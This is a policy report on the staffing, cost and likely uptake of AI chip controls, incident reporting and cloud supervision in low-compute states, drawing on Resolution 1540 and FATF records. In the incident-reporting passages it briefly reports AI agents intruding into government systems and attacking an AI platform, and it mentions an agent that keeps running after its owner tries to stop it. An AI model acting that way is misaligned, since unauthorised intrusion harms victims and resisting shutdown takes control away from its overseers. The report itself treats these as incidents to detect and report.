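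ITU collected data in 2023 and 2024 on its 193 member states and Palestine. It counted 139 countries with an active national team and 55 that had none and were not setting one up. The share with a team was 89% among high-income countries, 70% among upper-middle-income, 67% among lower-middle-income and 46% among low-income ones. ITU has since invited countries to take part in a new edition of the index, but has not published a later count. It lists projects to set up teams in the Bahamas, Bermuda, the Gambia, Honduras, Kyrgyzstan and Suriname.

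The number of teams that could handle an AI incident is certainly lower than 139, because the index records whether a team exists, not how good it is. Membership of a professional network, through which a team can reach colleagues abroad, may be a better sign that the team is functional. Ninety-eight countries reported links to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) or its European counterpart. If all 98 have a national team, 41 countries have a team without such links.

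Recognising that an AI agent caused an intrusion is hard even for a good team. An agent may try many methods quickly and work from a cloud company's network addresses, but a human attacker with ordinary software may do the same. The conclusive evidence is in the developer's records of what its agents did. The team can realistically notice the intrusion, save the logs, and send the times and network addresses to the developers. With those details, OpenAI could have searched one hour of its records for one website, which is far easier than reviewing billions of runs. For this to work, developers would have to answer such requests, and only the countries where they are based could reliably make them.

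### Filing reports and receiving them

For this duty, a low-compute state would therefore need only a contact point that somebody checks every day, including weekends, and an instruction to public agencies and utilities to report intrusions to the national team and keep their logs for at least six months. The UN has run a directory of national contact points for cyber incidents since 2024, but it is for governments, so an AI company would have to go through its own government. If a similar list had been open to developers, OpenAI would not have had to use a mailbox meant for the public. A country with no emergency team could name a neighbour's or a regional team to receive warnings for it, if that team agreed.

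Host states should also require data centres and cloud providers to report incidents, such as a theft of model weights, a customer's machines attacking other networks, or an agent that keeps running after its owner has tried to stop it. As with customer checks, the main duty belongs with whoever controls the machines. The legal protection Australia is considering would be worth copying, because providers may hide incidents if they could lose their licence for reporting them.

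On this evidence, low-compute states would gain more from receiving reports than from filing them. They would file almost nothing because they have no developer and few hosts, but their public websites are as exposed to foreign AI agents as Australia's. Services Australia learned from one email about a security hole that any attacker could have used and that its own staff had missed for twelve weeks. But a warning helps only if the government can repair the server, and many small agencies depend on an outside contractor for that.

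The claim is weaker for host states, which may be the only ones to see a theft of weights or a misused cluster. Reports from victims can also matter to everyone else. If Australia had noticed the intrusion in June and told OpenAI, the company would have known that its agents were breaking into outside systems weeks before they attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

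## How many people and how much money would enforcement take?

An official who checks an incident mailbox for half an hour every day spends 183 hours a year on it. That is about an eighth of a working year, if an official has 1,500 hours left for actual tasks after holidays, training and meetings. The same arithmetic works for the other duties in the minimum package:

staff needed = cases per year × hours per case ÷ 1,500

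The 1,500 hours are a guess, and anything from 1,300 to 1,700 would be reasonable. The method is standard. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, explains in *Export Controls* (2025) that a staffing estimate requires knowing the work activities, how often they occur and how long they take. GAO found that BIS, the largest export control office in the world, counted its activities but not the hours they took, and had last assessed its whole workload in 2016. The estimate for Fiji below is therefore rough. It uses figures from existing offices where possible and guesses for the rest.

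### Hours for each task

| Function | Hours per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the law | 300 | Guess |
| Issuing permits | Applications × 8.6 | US licensing staff |
| Customs targeting | Declarations × share flagged × 2 | Guess |
| Inspecting small sites | Visits × 14 | US checks abroad |
| Inspecting large sites | Visits × (40 + servers opened) | Guess |
| Supervising cloud providers | Providers × 160, plus reports and ownership queries × 4 | Guess |
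| Incident contact point | 365 × 0.5 | Guess |
| Investigating offences | Open cases × 188 | US investigators |

BIS processed 37,943 licence applications in 2023 with 218 posts on its licensing side, or about 8.6 working hours per application. This overstates the time BIS spends on each application, because the same staff also write regulations and classify products. But it excludes the time of reviewers in three other US departments.

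For small sites, the best comparison is the end-use check, in which an American official visits a foreign company to see whether controlled goods are where they should be. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) counted 2,988 such checks in two years. BIS had 11 officers and one analyst abroad at the time, plus two agents who travelled from the United States. They averaged about 107 checks per person per year, or one every 14 working hours. Including the eight specialists the auditors interviewed about choosing the checks would raise the time to 22 hours per check. The auditors also found missing documents and unfinished follow-up, so careful work would take longer.

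A large data centre takes much more time because inspectors have to open servers. At a site with 10,000 H100s, they would open about 38 servers to check for 750 missing chips, or about 970 to check for 16, using the sampling method described earlier. If each server takes one person-hour, and travel, records and the report take another 40, a visit takes about 78 person-hours in the first case and about 1,010 in the second.

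The customs formula assumes an average of two hours per flagged consignment, with an hour to check the papers of each one and a five-hour physical inspection for one in five. The share flagged is harder to estimate. With a threshold of 16 chips, officers are looking for two servers, and the estimate assumes they flag 1% of declarations under the relevant HS codes. With a threshold of 750 chips, they are looking for goods worth about $23 million at 2025 prices. The estimate assumes they still flag 0.2% of declarations, because smugglers could split such an order.

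The 160 hours for cloud providers cover twenty customer files at six hours each, plus 40 hours for test applications and the report. Each report from a provider takes four hours to handle, as does each question from abroad about who owns a company.

Investigators' time depends on how long cases stay open. According to the Inspector General's audit, a case at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) generally takes four to five years, and BIS had closed seven of the 290 Russia and Belarus cases it opened in the period the audit covered. A state that opens two cases a year would therefore have about nine open at any time. According to the *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), BIS field agents handled 23 cases each, compared with 6 to 10 for similar agents at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations. BIS said this load kept its agents from pursuing many potential violations.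 At eight cases per investigator, each open case takes 188 hours a year.

### The work before the first permit

Writing the law is mostly one-off work. The Philippines, for example, passed a law on trade in weapons-related goods and technology in November 2015, partly to carry out Resolution 1540. About forty government agencies then helped draft the detailed rules, according to the 2020 annual report of the country's Strategic Trade Management Office. If each agency lent one official for five weeks, the drafting would have taken 8,000 hours, or 5.3 working years. A small state that adapted another country's text and consulted six ministries might need less than one working year.

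The calendar time was much longer. The Philippine office accepted its first applications for export permits in July 2020, more than four and a half years after the law passed. It planned to regulate transit and transhipment by 2025. Imports, which a host state would most need to control, were to follow by 2028, thirteen years after the law.

By the end of 2020 the Philippine office had 29 named staff. It had written to or met 500 companies, registered 25 and issued two export permits. Its workload has since grown. *Philippine Strategic Trade Management Updates*, an October 2024 presentation (Sacedon-Dimayacyac, 2024), lists 83 permits, 26 audits, 16 enforcement cases and 561 requests to classify a product. Even if all 83 permits fell in one year, that would be about three for each of the 29 people listed in 2020, compared with 174 applications for each licensing post at BIS. This doesn't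 necessarily mean the Philippine staff are less efficient, because an office needs lawyers, engineers, investigators and a database before it can issue one permit properly, and it can then issue many more without growing much.

These preparations are a fixed cost, since many of them depend on what the law requires rather than on how much a state trades. *All About Operative Paragraph 3 (c) and (d)*, a paper from the UN's crime and justice research institute (UNICRI), lists 16 elements that the UN examines in states' border and export controls, including brokering, transit, financing and end-user controls. A state with no relevant trade still has to put most of these into law and keep someone who understands them.

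### Three invented states

The estimate uses three imaginary states. The island has a few AI servers at a university and no cloud provider. The trading hub has a large port and airport and one data centre with 10,000 H100s. The host state has four data centres of that size and moderate trade.

All the activity figures in the next table are guesses. Governments can replace those in the first row with data from their own customs systems. UN Comtrade, the public database of trade statistics, records the value and quantity of goods under each HS code but not the number of declarations. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents and the second is for a threshold of 750.

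| Activity per year | Island | Trading hub | Host state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations under the relevant codes | 1,000 | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| Permit applications | 2 / 0 | 1,000 / 100 | 300 / 50 |
| Large sites, each visited twice | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Visits to small clusters and suspect server rooms | 6 / 0 | 300 / 20 | 400 / 20 |
| Cloud providers supervised | 0 | 10 / 2 | 8 / 4 |
| Provider reports and ownership queries | 50 / 5 | 500 / 10 | 1,000 / 30 |
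| New investigations, each open for 4.5 years | 0.1 / 0 | 10 / 2 | 5 / 1 |

The hub and the host state each get eight fixed posts: a head, a lawyer, two engineers, two data analysts and two liaison officers, who also look after the incident contact point. The island gets the equivalent of one and a half posts. That covers 300 hours a year to update the law, 183 for the contact point, 300 for customs risk rules and training, 750 to check entries in the company-ownership register, 450 for reports and meetings abroad, and 300 for management and holiday cover.

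Under the formulas, the three states need the following staff, in full-time posts. The totals come from unrounded figures.

| | Island, 16 | Island, 750 | Hub, 16 | Hub, 750 | Host, 16 | Host, 750 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed posts | 1.5 | 1.5 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Permits | 0.0 | 0 | 5.7 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| Customs checks | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Site inspections | 0.1 | 0 | 4.1 | 0.3 | 9.1 | 0.6 |
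| Cloud and ownership checks | 0.1 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Investigations | 0.1 | 0 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| **Total** | **1.8** | **1.5** | **32.6** | **11.6** | **26.5** | **10.2** |

For example, customs checks in the hub at the lower threshold would cover 1% of 500,000 declarations and take 2 hours each. That is 10,000 hours of work, or 6.7 officers at 1,500 hours each.

Lowering the threshold from 750 chips to 16 nearly triples the staff of the hub and the host state. The work that grows with activity rises about sevenfold in the hub and eightfold in the host state, but the eight fixed posts stay the same. The threshold hardly affects the island's staffing, because at least 85% of the work there is fixed in either case. A desk staffed day and night would affect it much more. It needs 8,760 hours a year, or 5.8 people, which would take the island from 1.8 posts to about 7.5.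 Having an official check messages once a day and the existing emergency team answer a telephone at night would take a fraction of those hours.

The hub's 33 posts are close to the 29 names in the Philippine report, but partly by coincidence. The Philippine office controls a much wider range of goods, whose exports the government put at $4.5 billion in 2022, according to Manila Bulletin's *PH exports of strategic goods likely hit $4.5 B in 2022* (2023), but it does not inspect data centres or supervise cloud companies. It also borrows staff from other agencies for committees on technical advice, risk assessment and enforcement, so its real workforce is larger than 29. The size of the island's own financial intelligence unit or nuclear regulator, if it has one, would be a better check.

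### Which guesses matter most

In the hub, the number of staff needed depends heavily on the share of declarations the customs software flags. If it flags 3% instead of 1%, the hub needs 20 officers for customs checks alone, and at 0.3% it needs two. Good data can replace a lot of staff. The Inspector General's auditors found BIS specialists searching millions of shipping records largely by hand and in spreadsheets, each with their own method. One looked at transactions up to 12 months old and another went back five years. The Philippine office has a cheaper arrangement. It receives export declarations from customs every month, merges them with a short program and loads them into a database, because the file is too long for a spreadsheet. It can then pick out unusual buyers and routes, and it works with customs to update the list of HS codes that trigger a check. One or two analysts could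 probably run something similar in most countries.

In the host state, opening servers takes more staff time than any other task. At the lower threshold, eight visits a year to large sites take 8,080 hours, or 5.4 posts. If inspectors counted everything once and then relied on seals and cameras, they might need to open only 38 servers on later visits. That would save about five posts, minus the staff time needed to install and watch the cameras.

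If every activity figure in the table doubled, the hub would need 57 people at the lower threshold and the host state 45. The island would need 2.1.

### The bill

Staff posts at the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) are expensive. In 2024 BIS received $74.2 million for 218 licensing-side posts and $86.0 million for 247 enforcement posts, or about $340,000 and $348,000 per post, including offices, computers and other overheads. For 2026 it asked for another $106 million to add 226 enforcement posts, or about $469,000 per post.

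Most other governments pay far less. The estimate assumes a full cost per post of $40,000 on the island, $60,000 in the host state and $150,000 in the hub, but actual costs could easily be half or double these.

| Yearly cost | Threshold of 16 | Threshold of 750 |
|---|---|---|
| Island | $72,000 | $62,000 |
| Trading hub | $4.9 million | $1.7 million |
| Host state | $1.6 million | $0.6 million |

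At American prices, the lower threshold would cost the hub $11 million and the host state $9 million. Either sum is less than the value of the 30 AI servers that Malaysian customs intercepted in October 2026. Money is therefore a weak excuse for not enforcing the rules. Cargo delays and lost investment probably matter more to either government.

The island's bill is tiny by international standards. If the roughly 160 UN members without a specialised AI data centre all resembled the island, they would together need some 290 people and $11 million a year, about a tenth of the enforcement increase that BIS requested in one budget. Many are much larger than the island, so the true total would be higher, but donors could still afford it. The main burden on each government is staffing, since losing two officials would noticeably affect a ministry of thirty.

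### Skills that are hard to hire

A small state would struggle to fill some of the posts at any salary it could offer. At the end of the 2024 budget year, 52 of the 585 posts BIS had money for were vacant. BIS had 33 technical staff to advise roughly 150 criminal investigators on whether a product needed a licence, and it asked for 19 more engineers and scientists to keep up with the number of investigators it planned to hire.

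A bill before the US Congress would let BIS hire up to 25 technical experts outside the normal civil service rules. In *H.R. 7003, BIS Strategic Talent Recruitment to Enhance National Guardrails* (2026), CBO, Congress's budget office, estimates that each expert would cost about $390,000 a year and that all 25 would be at work by the end of fiscal year 2027. If each of the host state's two engineers cost that much, its yearly cost at the higher threshold would rise from $0.6 million to about $1.3 million.

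The engineers would have to recognise unfamiliar accelerators, calculate their performance and notice when an operator's explanation makes no sense. Such people can usually earn more at a data-centre company. The Philippine office employs graduates in physics, chemistry and electronics, and can consult ten government bodies, including a nuclear research institute and an institute for advanced technology. The island has no such institutes. It would also have trouble finding investigators who can trace ownership through several countries, and it would need at least one official whom foreign agencies trust with confidential information. Building that trust takes years. The Philippine office's staff received training from the United States, Japan, Germany and the European Union, among others. A small office that sends its only specialist on such courses may lose all that knowledge when the specialist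 changes jobs.

American officers abroad could do only a few of the site checks. BIS had 12 officers overseas in mid-2025. The U.S. Congress's *Export Controls Enforcement Act* (2025), a bill to add more, noted that dozens of countries had no officer assigned to them. The number has risen since, and BIS has asked to increase it from 25 to over 65, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*. At the earlier rate of 107 checks per person, 65 officers would make about 7,000 checks a year, for all countries and all controlled goods. At the lower threshold, the host state in the estimate would alone need 400 visits to small sites. BIS also chooses its checks by American priorities, so it is unlikely to send anyone to a university server room in the Pacific.

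### Could existing staff absorb the work?

The island appears to need no new posts. Customs officers already inspect cargo, and the telecommunications regulator already deals with computer networks. At the threshold of 16 chips, the customs service would spend 20 hours a year examining ten suspicious consignments, and the regulator would spend 84 hours a year on six site visits.

However, these two offices would account for only 604 of the island's 2,688 hours a year, or 22%. Customs would spend 337 hours if it also handled the permits and kept its risk rules and training up to date. The regulator would spend 267, including time for the contact point. The company registrar would spend the most time, 950 hours, checking entries and answering questions from abroad. The rest would go to government lawyers, the officials who report to foreign partners, the police and whoever coordinates them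 all. If the registrar already verifies owners under anti-money-laundering rules, the island saves 750 hours and needs about 1.3 posts instead of 1.8.

The quality of the work is a more serious problem than the hours it takes. For some of its checks on exported firearms, BIS relies on staff of the International Trade Administration, whose main job is to promote American exports. GAO found that without guidance for them, BIS had no reasonable assurance that they were qualified or impartial, and that monitoring could be inconsistent without dedicated staff. These employees at least worked for a rich government and had colleagues to consult. A customs officer on the island who sees one AI server every few years will probably have forgotten the training by the time the next one arrives.

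The objection therefore holds for the island's routine tasks if coordination is someone's main job. One official could keep the list of controlled chips, know whom to call at the manufacturer and at BIS, and answer questions from customs officers and the registrar. Without that person, each office could reasonably assume that another was responsible, and the existing staff would have the duty but mostly not carry it out. In the hub and the host state, the lower threshold would take 25 or more people away from other work, so the governments would have to hire.

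## What does the record of Security Council resolution 1540 predict?

Even a government that can afford the staff might not act. Resolution 1540 is the closest precedent for an AI duty on every state, because in 2004 the Security Council bound all UN members at once, including many with no nuclear material and no plans to acquire any. The Council's committee for the resolution has since tracked which laws each state has passed, and its records show which parts of such a duty governments carry out quickly and which they neglect.

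### What the resolution requires

The first group of duties is criminal law. Every state must make it an offence for anyone outside government to make, acquire, possess, transport, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery, such as missiles. It must also be an offence to attempt, assist or finance any of these acts. Under the second group, states must account for and guard dangerous materials. The third is border control, including action against smugglers and against brokers, who arrange deals between other parties. The fourth is control over exports, transit, transhipment and re-export.

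The resolution calls for "appropriate" and "effective" measures without defining either word. The Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* notes that countries differ in what they consider appropriate. An AI rule with a fixed chip threshold would leave less room for differing interpretations.

The 1540 Committee keeps a table, called a matrix, for each state. In 2016 each matrix had 332 fields, one for each combination of measure and weapon type. According to the Committee's *1540 Matrices*, an "X" means that the Committee has found evidence of a relevant measure, though that measure may not fully meet the obligation. A question mark means that the laws cited may be incomplete or irrelevant, and a blank means that the Committee has too little information. The enforcement fields mostly show whether a law has penalties, not how often officials have stopped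 a shipment or charged anyone. The Committee itself says the matrices are not a tool for measuring compliance.

### Which measures came first

The *Report of the Security Council Committee established pursuant to resolution 1540 (2004)* (2016) compares the Committee's matrices of 2008, 2011 and 2016, about four, seven and twelve years after the resolution. The table gives the number of states with each measure, using the nuclear figures where the Committee counts the three types of weapon separately.

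| Measure | 2008 | 2011 | 2016 | Share of UN members, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal framework for border control | 114 | 163 | 178 | 92% |
| First report to the Committee | – | about 168 | 176 | 91% |
| Ban on financing | 66 | 124 | 158 | 82% |
| Ban on assisting | 67 | 102 | 148 | 77% |
| Ban on manufacture | – | 115 | 146 | 76% |
| Export control law | – | 116 | 137 | 71% |
| Export licensing | – | 90 | 114 | 59% |
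| Physical protection of materials | 61 | 74 | 94 | 49% |
| End-user controls | – | 71 | 77 | 40% |
| Controls on brokering | 59 | 74 | 65 | 34% |
| Controls on transport services | – | – | 41 at most | 21% |
| Ban on means of delivery | – | 40 | 41 | 21% |

General border laws and criminal prohibitions spread fastest. Export licensing took longer. After twelve years, most states still lacked the controls that matter most to a trading hub, which are those on end users, brokers and carriers.

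States passed laws fastest where another agreement already required them. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its parties to adopt many of the same prohibitions, and 161 states had banned private manufacture of chemical weapons by 2016, compared with 129 for biological weapons. The bans on financing came mostly from laws against terrorist financing and money laundering. By contrast, no treaty on nuclear weapons or terrorism covers nuclear delivery systems, and only one more state banned them between 2011 and 2016. A ban on large training runs would start from the same position, since no treaty requires one.

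More states had laws than had penalties for breaking them. Safeguards agreements with the IAEA gave 179 states a legal framework for accounting for nuclear material, but only 108 had measures to enforce it. For the ban on manufacturing nuclear weapons, the figures were 146 and 117.

The growth in the table partly reflects better searching. When the Committee's experts updated the matrices, they found laws from before 2010 that earlier versions had missed. They also read some laws more strictly and removed measures they had previously counted. The Committee says this stricter reading is why the count of measures on biological materials fell, and it may also explain why the number of states with brokering controls fell from 74 to 65.

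### Which states did more

Regions differ most in their border and export controls. The next table shows the share of all possible measures that the Committee had recorded by 2016.

| Region | Prohibitions | Securing materials | Border and export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 48% | 27% | 18% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 74% | 37% | 26% |
| Asia-Pacific | 61% | 33% | 36% |
| Eastern Europe | 89% | 68% | 82% |
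| Western Europe and others | 89% | 72% | 90% |

African states' implementation of border and export measures rose by six percentage points between 2011 and 2016. At that rate, they would need about 53 years to reach Eastern Europe's 2016 level. Their prohibitions grew faster, by 19 points, presumably because a parliament can pass a criminal ban without creating an office to run it.

The Eastern European figures reflect EU law as well as wealth. About half of that group belongs to the European Union, whose regulation on dual-use exports applies in every member state, and governments that hope to join have reason to copy it. A regional body that wrote one AI chip law for its members could have a similar effect. The African Union and the Caribbean Community are possible candidates, although neither has the EU's power to make directly binding law.

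The 1540 Committee reports that regions that use less nuclear energy have taken fewer measures to secure nuclear material. One region has about 500 civil nuclear facilities and another has four. If chips follow the same pattern, states with little compute would be the last to write rules for them, and their officials would reasonably spend their time on other work first.

States that attended more events about the resolution also had more measures in place. The Committee admits that this may only show which governments were already interested. Of the 27 states that went to more than twenty events, 22 had offered to help others, so many of them probably had good controls already. The correlation is therefore poor evidence that workshops on AI chips would lead to laws.

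### Signs of strain

Most governments reported early and then largely stopped. Of the 430 reports the Committee had received by April 2016, 331 arrived between 2004 and 2008. Sixty-three states had sent only one. In the five years to April 2016, UN members sent 80 reports in total. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require each party to update its chip register at least every 90 days. If every UN member took part, that would come to about 3,900 updates in five years.

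By the end of 2022, 185 states had sent a first report and eight still had not, according to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Committee* (2023). The number with a national contact point had risen to 142. Only 38 states had written a voluntary action plan, according to the Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2022).

A state can easily name a contact point, but the contact may not answer. The Stimson Center describes a survey of the 123 states that had a contact point in 2020. The survey reached 105 of the contacts and received 34 replies, and many contacts had difficulty with reporting or were unclear about their role. More would probably respond to an urgent warning than to a survey, but the low response rate is still a bad sign for an incident mailbox that somebody has to read every day.

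The Committee was supposed to match states that needed help with those that offered it. *Non-Proliferation (1540 Committee)* (2016), by the research organisation Security Council Report, counted 14 requests and 45 offers since the previous review, very few of which had led to actual help. In 2015 Zambia asked for customs training, help with drafting laws, and equipment to identify sensitive goods at border posts, which resembles what it might ask for under an AI rule. South Africa and three international organisations responded. In 2013 Iraq had asked only for help in using the EU's control lists, and the Committee's record shows no offer in reply.

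States then largely stopped asking for help. The Committee received four requests in 2021 and no new requests to be matched with donors in 2022, although Madagascar and Sierra Leone sought support for national events. The pandemic may have contributed, but the Committee had already noted a decline in 2016 and suggested that it might be due to the lack of responses and of actual help. An AI rule that promised assistance would need its own money and staff from the start, because a list of willing donors has not been enough.

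The Committee's own staff was also small, with an average of about six experts on duty between 2011 and 2016, out of a possible nine. They could visit a state only if it invited them, and the Committee made 21 visits in those five years. At that rate, visiting every UN member once would take 46 years. In 2011 the Council asked the Committee to consider a technical guide to help states carry out the resolution, but the Stimson Center says the Committee did not achieve this aim. Without such a guide, each government had to work out for itself what the resolution's general words meant for its customs service.

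The Stimson Center adds that the experts had no mandate to tell a state which duties to put first, so governments chose what they cared about or could get help with. Malawi's 2014 request for help, for example, combined border training with better surveillance of infectious diseases. States seem more likely to carry out duties that also serve a local purpose. For AI, the most obvious example is the incident contact point.

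### The dispute over the Council's right to legislate

The Council usually acts on a particular conflict or country. Resolution 1540 instead required all states to pass certain laws, with no end date, and some states thought this exceeded the Council's powers. According to the Stimson Center, India objected in 2004 to the Council's "new and wider powers of legislation" and asked who would monitor the monitors. The sponsors added references to cooperation through regional and international organisations, and the Council adopted the resolution unanimously.

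Governments cooperated despite the objection. India itself was among those that offered help when Cabo Verde asked for it in 2015. But the dispute probably helped keep the Committee weak. In 2016 its members were still arguing about whether experts could propose visits on their own initiative. Some also feared "naming and shaming" or too great a burden on small countries that posed no risk, according to Security Council Report.

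A Council decision on AI would meet stronger resistance than resolution 1540 did. In 2004 hardly any government wanted terrorists to have nuclear weapons, so the argument was mainly about who should write the law. Many developing countries want more access to AI chips and models, so they would also object to the law's content. They would also notice that the United States and China, which have most of the frontier developers, could veto any rule that bound them too tightly.

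Most governments would probably still file a declaration, since that takes little effort and avoids a quarrel with the permanent members. They could act on their disagreement by neglecting the permits and inspections, which are harder for outsiders to see.

### A forecast for five and ten years

The ranges below are this report's own estimates of what would happen if the Council imposed the minimum package's customs, reporting and criminal-law duties. Each range is meant to contain the true figure about four times out of five. Percentages are of the roughly 173 UN members with no AI industry.

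Leaving out the twenty or so states with an AI industry lowers the comparison figures slightly. If all twenty had export licensing by 2016, the share among the others was 94 out of 173, or 54% instead of 59%.

"On paper" means that the state has passed the law, issued the customs instruction, named the contact or filed the declaration. "In use" means that officials have applied the rule to a real case in the past two years or passed an outside test. A declaration counts as in use if the state has updated it within the past year.

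| AI duty | On paper after 5 years | In use after 5 years | On paper after 10 years | In use after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring chips and sites | 65–85% | 10–25% | 80–95% | 10–30% |
| Incident contact point | 50–70% | 20–35% | 65–85% | 30–50% |
| Customs check for AI chips | 25–45% | 8–20% | 45–70% | 15–30% |
| Criminal offences | 15–35% | 0–5% | 30–60% | 2–10% |
| Export and transit permits | 15–30% | 5–10% | 30–50% | 10–20% |

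**Declarations** correspond to the national reports under resolution 1540. About 87% of states had sent a first report after seven years. States sent 80 reports over the next five years, an average of 16 a year, so at most 8% of states reported in a typical year. The estimate for AI is higher because many low-compute states could renew a declaration of "no large clusters" with a one-page form.

**Contact points** took longer under resolution 1540, and 74% of states had one after eighteen years. An AI contact could be in place sooner because most countries already have a computer emergency team that could do the job. The low estimates for use reflect the survey, in which 34 of 123 contacts replied. They also assume that someone regularly sends test messages, since a dead address could otherwise stay on the list for years.

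**Customs checks** are harder to compare. After four years 59% of states had border laws, and after seven years 84% did, but the Committee counted general laws that don't mention particular goods. The forecast requires a written instruction or a risk rule that mentions AI chips. A closer comparison is the number of states with a list of controlled nuclear items, which was 94 (49%) after twelve years.

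The help that border officers received under resolution 1540 was mostly radiation scanners and UNCTAD's customs software. The scanners can't identify an H100, but the software could include a rule that flags AI servers. If UNCTAD sent one such rule to all the customs services that use its system, the share of states that have a check, at least on paper, could rise well above the forecast within a year or two, though officers would still have to act on the alerts.

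**Criminal offences** could be adopted at different rates. A ban on prohibited training runs resembles the ban on nuclear delivery systems, which was not based on an earlier treaty and which only 21% of states had adopted after twelve years. The theft of model weights is closer to crimes that states already recognise. Linear interpolation between the Committee's counts for assisting with nuclear weapons gives about 41% of states after five years and 67% after ten. The forecast falls between the two cases. Few states would ever use these laws, mainly because few would have a suspect, so the low figures for use do not necessarily mean that the laws have failed.

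**Export and transit permits** depend on the kind of state. Suppose that 30 of the 173 are trading hubs or host states, and that 60–80% of them and 8–20% of the others have a permit law after five years. Then:

(18 to 24) + (11 to 29) = 29 to 53 states, or 17–31%

After ten years, the total would be 54 to 86 states (31–50%), made up of 85–95% of the hubs and hosts and 20–40% of the others. Nearly all the permit systems in use would be in hubs and hosts, because a state that almost no chips pass through has little to license.

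States can also take years to apply a law at their ports after passing it. If a state passed an AI law three years after the Council's decision and then followed the Philippine timetable, it would receive its first permit application in the eighth year after the decision and begin regulating transit in the thirteenth.

### What could make the forecast wrong

The most obvious reason to expect better results is that AI chip rules would cover far fewer goods. Resolution 1540 covers pathogens, chemicals, nuclear material, missile parts and the technology behind them, whereas a list of the important accelerators would fit on a few pages. A shorter list should make customs officers' work easier and raise the share of rules in use. It would have less effect on whether states pass a law, because a licensing law can cover a hundred kinds of goods as easily as one. By 2016, 79 states still had no licensing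 for exports of nuclear-related materials.

Those older laws also give an AI rule a head start that resolution 1540 did not have. Many of the 137 states with export laws for nuclear materials could add AI chips to a control list by ministerial order, a step Malaysia was considering in 2025. If most of the 137 did so, the share of states with a permit rule could pass 50% well before the tenth year. But many of these states do not use their existing laws, and adding chips to an unused list would not change how their ports handle shipments.

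Chip rules would also go out of date faster than lists of dangerous chemicals. A state that copied the American thresholds and never updated them could still count as having a law ten years later, although that law might miss important new types of chip. The forecast for laws on paper would then overstate what the laws could do.

The largest difference from resolution 1540 is that chip exporters have leverage. A state that ignores the 1540 Committee loses nothing it wants, whereas the United States can refuse chip licences to a country with weak export controls. The forecast is therefore that most hubs and host states would pass a permit law within five years, faster than the record of resolution 1540 alone would suggest.

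Without that pressure, if the 30 hubs and host states behaved like the rest, the forecast share of the 173 with a permit law after ten years would fall from 31–50% to 20–40%. The forecast for permits in use would fall more, because almost all of them depend on those 30 governments. Those governments could lose interest if the United States relaxed its licensing.

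## What does the record of the Financial Action Task Force predict?

Resolution 1540 deals mainly with goods and criminal law, so its record is a poor guide to how states would supervise cloud companies and data centres. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has much more experience with rules that private firms must apply to their own customers. Unlike the 1540 Committee, it also sends assessors to each country to judge results.

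### How FATF grades countries

FATF's 38 member governments write its 40 recommendations. Another 167 jurisdictions have committed to the same rules through nine regional bodies without joining FATF itself. Assessors grade a country's laws against the 40 recommendations (technical compliance) and its results against 11 outcomes (effectiveness). Both scales have four grades, and FATF counts the top two as satisfactory.

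FATF can put a country with poor grades on a public list and keep it there until it has completed nearly all of an agreed plan. Unsatisfactory grades on 20 recommendations are enough to start a review. FATF also considers the size of the country's financial system, with a money supply of $5 billion as one threshold, so a very small economy can probably get poor grades with less risk of being listed.

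FATF (2022) compiled the grades of the 120 countries whose evaluations were finished by December 2021. The table gives the average share with a satisfactory grade.

| Group | Technical compliance | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| FATF members | 85% | 43% |
| Members of regional bodies only | 73% | 14% |
| All 120 | 76% | 21% |

Overall technical compliance was only 36% in 2012, and governments have passed many laws under this system since then. But even the countries that write the rules fell short on more than half of the outcomes. In the *Declaration of the Ministers of the Financial Action Task Force* (2022), their ministers also promised to fix "significant" gaps in their own laws.

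Results were particularly poor in the areas closest to cloud customer checks. Only 10% of countries supervised firms effectively, and only 3% were effective at getting firms to check their customers, keep records and report suspicious transactions. The minimum package would also require every state to record company ownership, an area where 52% of countries had adequate laws but only 9% were effective.

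Laws have improved further since then. NGM's *About the FATF*, a summary of FATF's 2024–2025 annual report, puts technical compliance above 75% in all major areas. Effectiveness figures are harder to update, because FATF has begun a new round of evaluations that puts more weight on results. FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings*, updated in September 2026, has separate tables for the old and new methods, and an average across both would combine ratings from different tests.

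### Virtual assets

In October 2018 FATF extended Recommendation 15, a rule about new technologies, to virtual assets such as bitcoin, and in June 2019 it specified what states must do. States must license or register the exchanges and other firms that deal in these assets, supervise them, and make them identify their customers. Under the "Travel Rule", a firm that transfers virtual assets must also pass on data about the sender and the recipient. A state may ban these firms instead of regulating them.

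The extension of FATF standards to crypto firms is the closest precedent for cloud customer checks. The industry was new, few regulators understood it, and a firm in one small country could serve customers everywhere. A counterpart to the Travel Rule would require a reseller that rents 1,000 chips from a cloud company and rents them out again to tell that company who the final customers are.

The extension lowered some countries' grades. Albania fell from largely compliant with Recommendation 15 in 2018 to partially compliant in 2023, according to a January 2025 ratings table in FATF (2025). Progress elsewhere has been slow, according to the latest yearly update, FATF (2026).

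| Year | Satisfactory grade on Recommendation 15 | Jurisdictions that had licensed a firm | Jurisdictions with a Travel Rule law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 25 of 98 (26%) | – | 35 of 90 (39%) |
| 2024 | 33 of 130 (25%) | 69 of 94 (73%) | 65 of 94 (69%) |
| 2025 | 41 of 138 (30%) | 76 of 117 (65%) | 85 of 117 (73%) |
| 2026 | 52 of 149 (35%) | 76 of 130 (58%) | 91 of 109 (83%) |

Assessors gave the grades, whereas governments reported the other figures themselves. The Travel Rule percentages make progress look faster than it was. The number of jurisdictions with a law grew by 30, then 20, then six. The percentage still rose by ten percentage points in the last year, partly because eight fewer jurisdictions answered the question.

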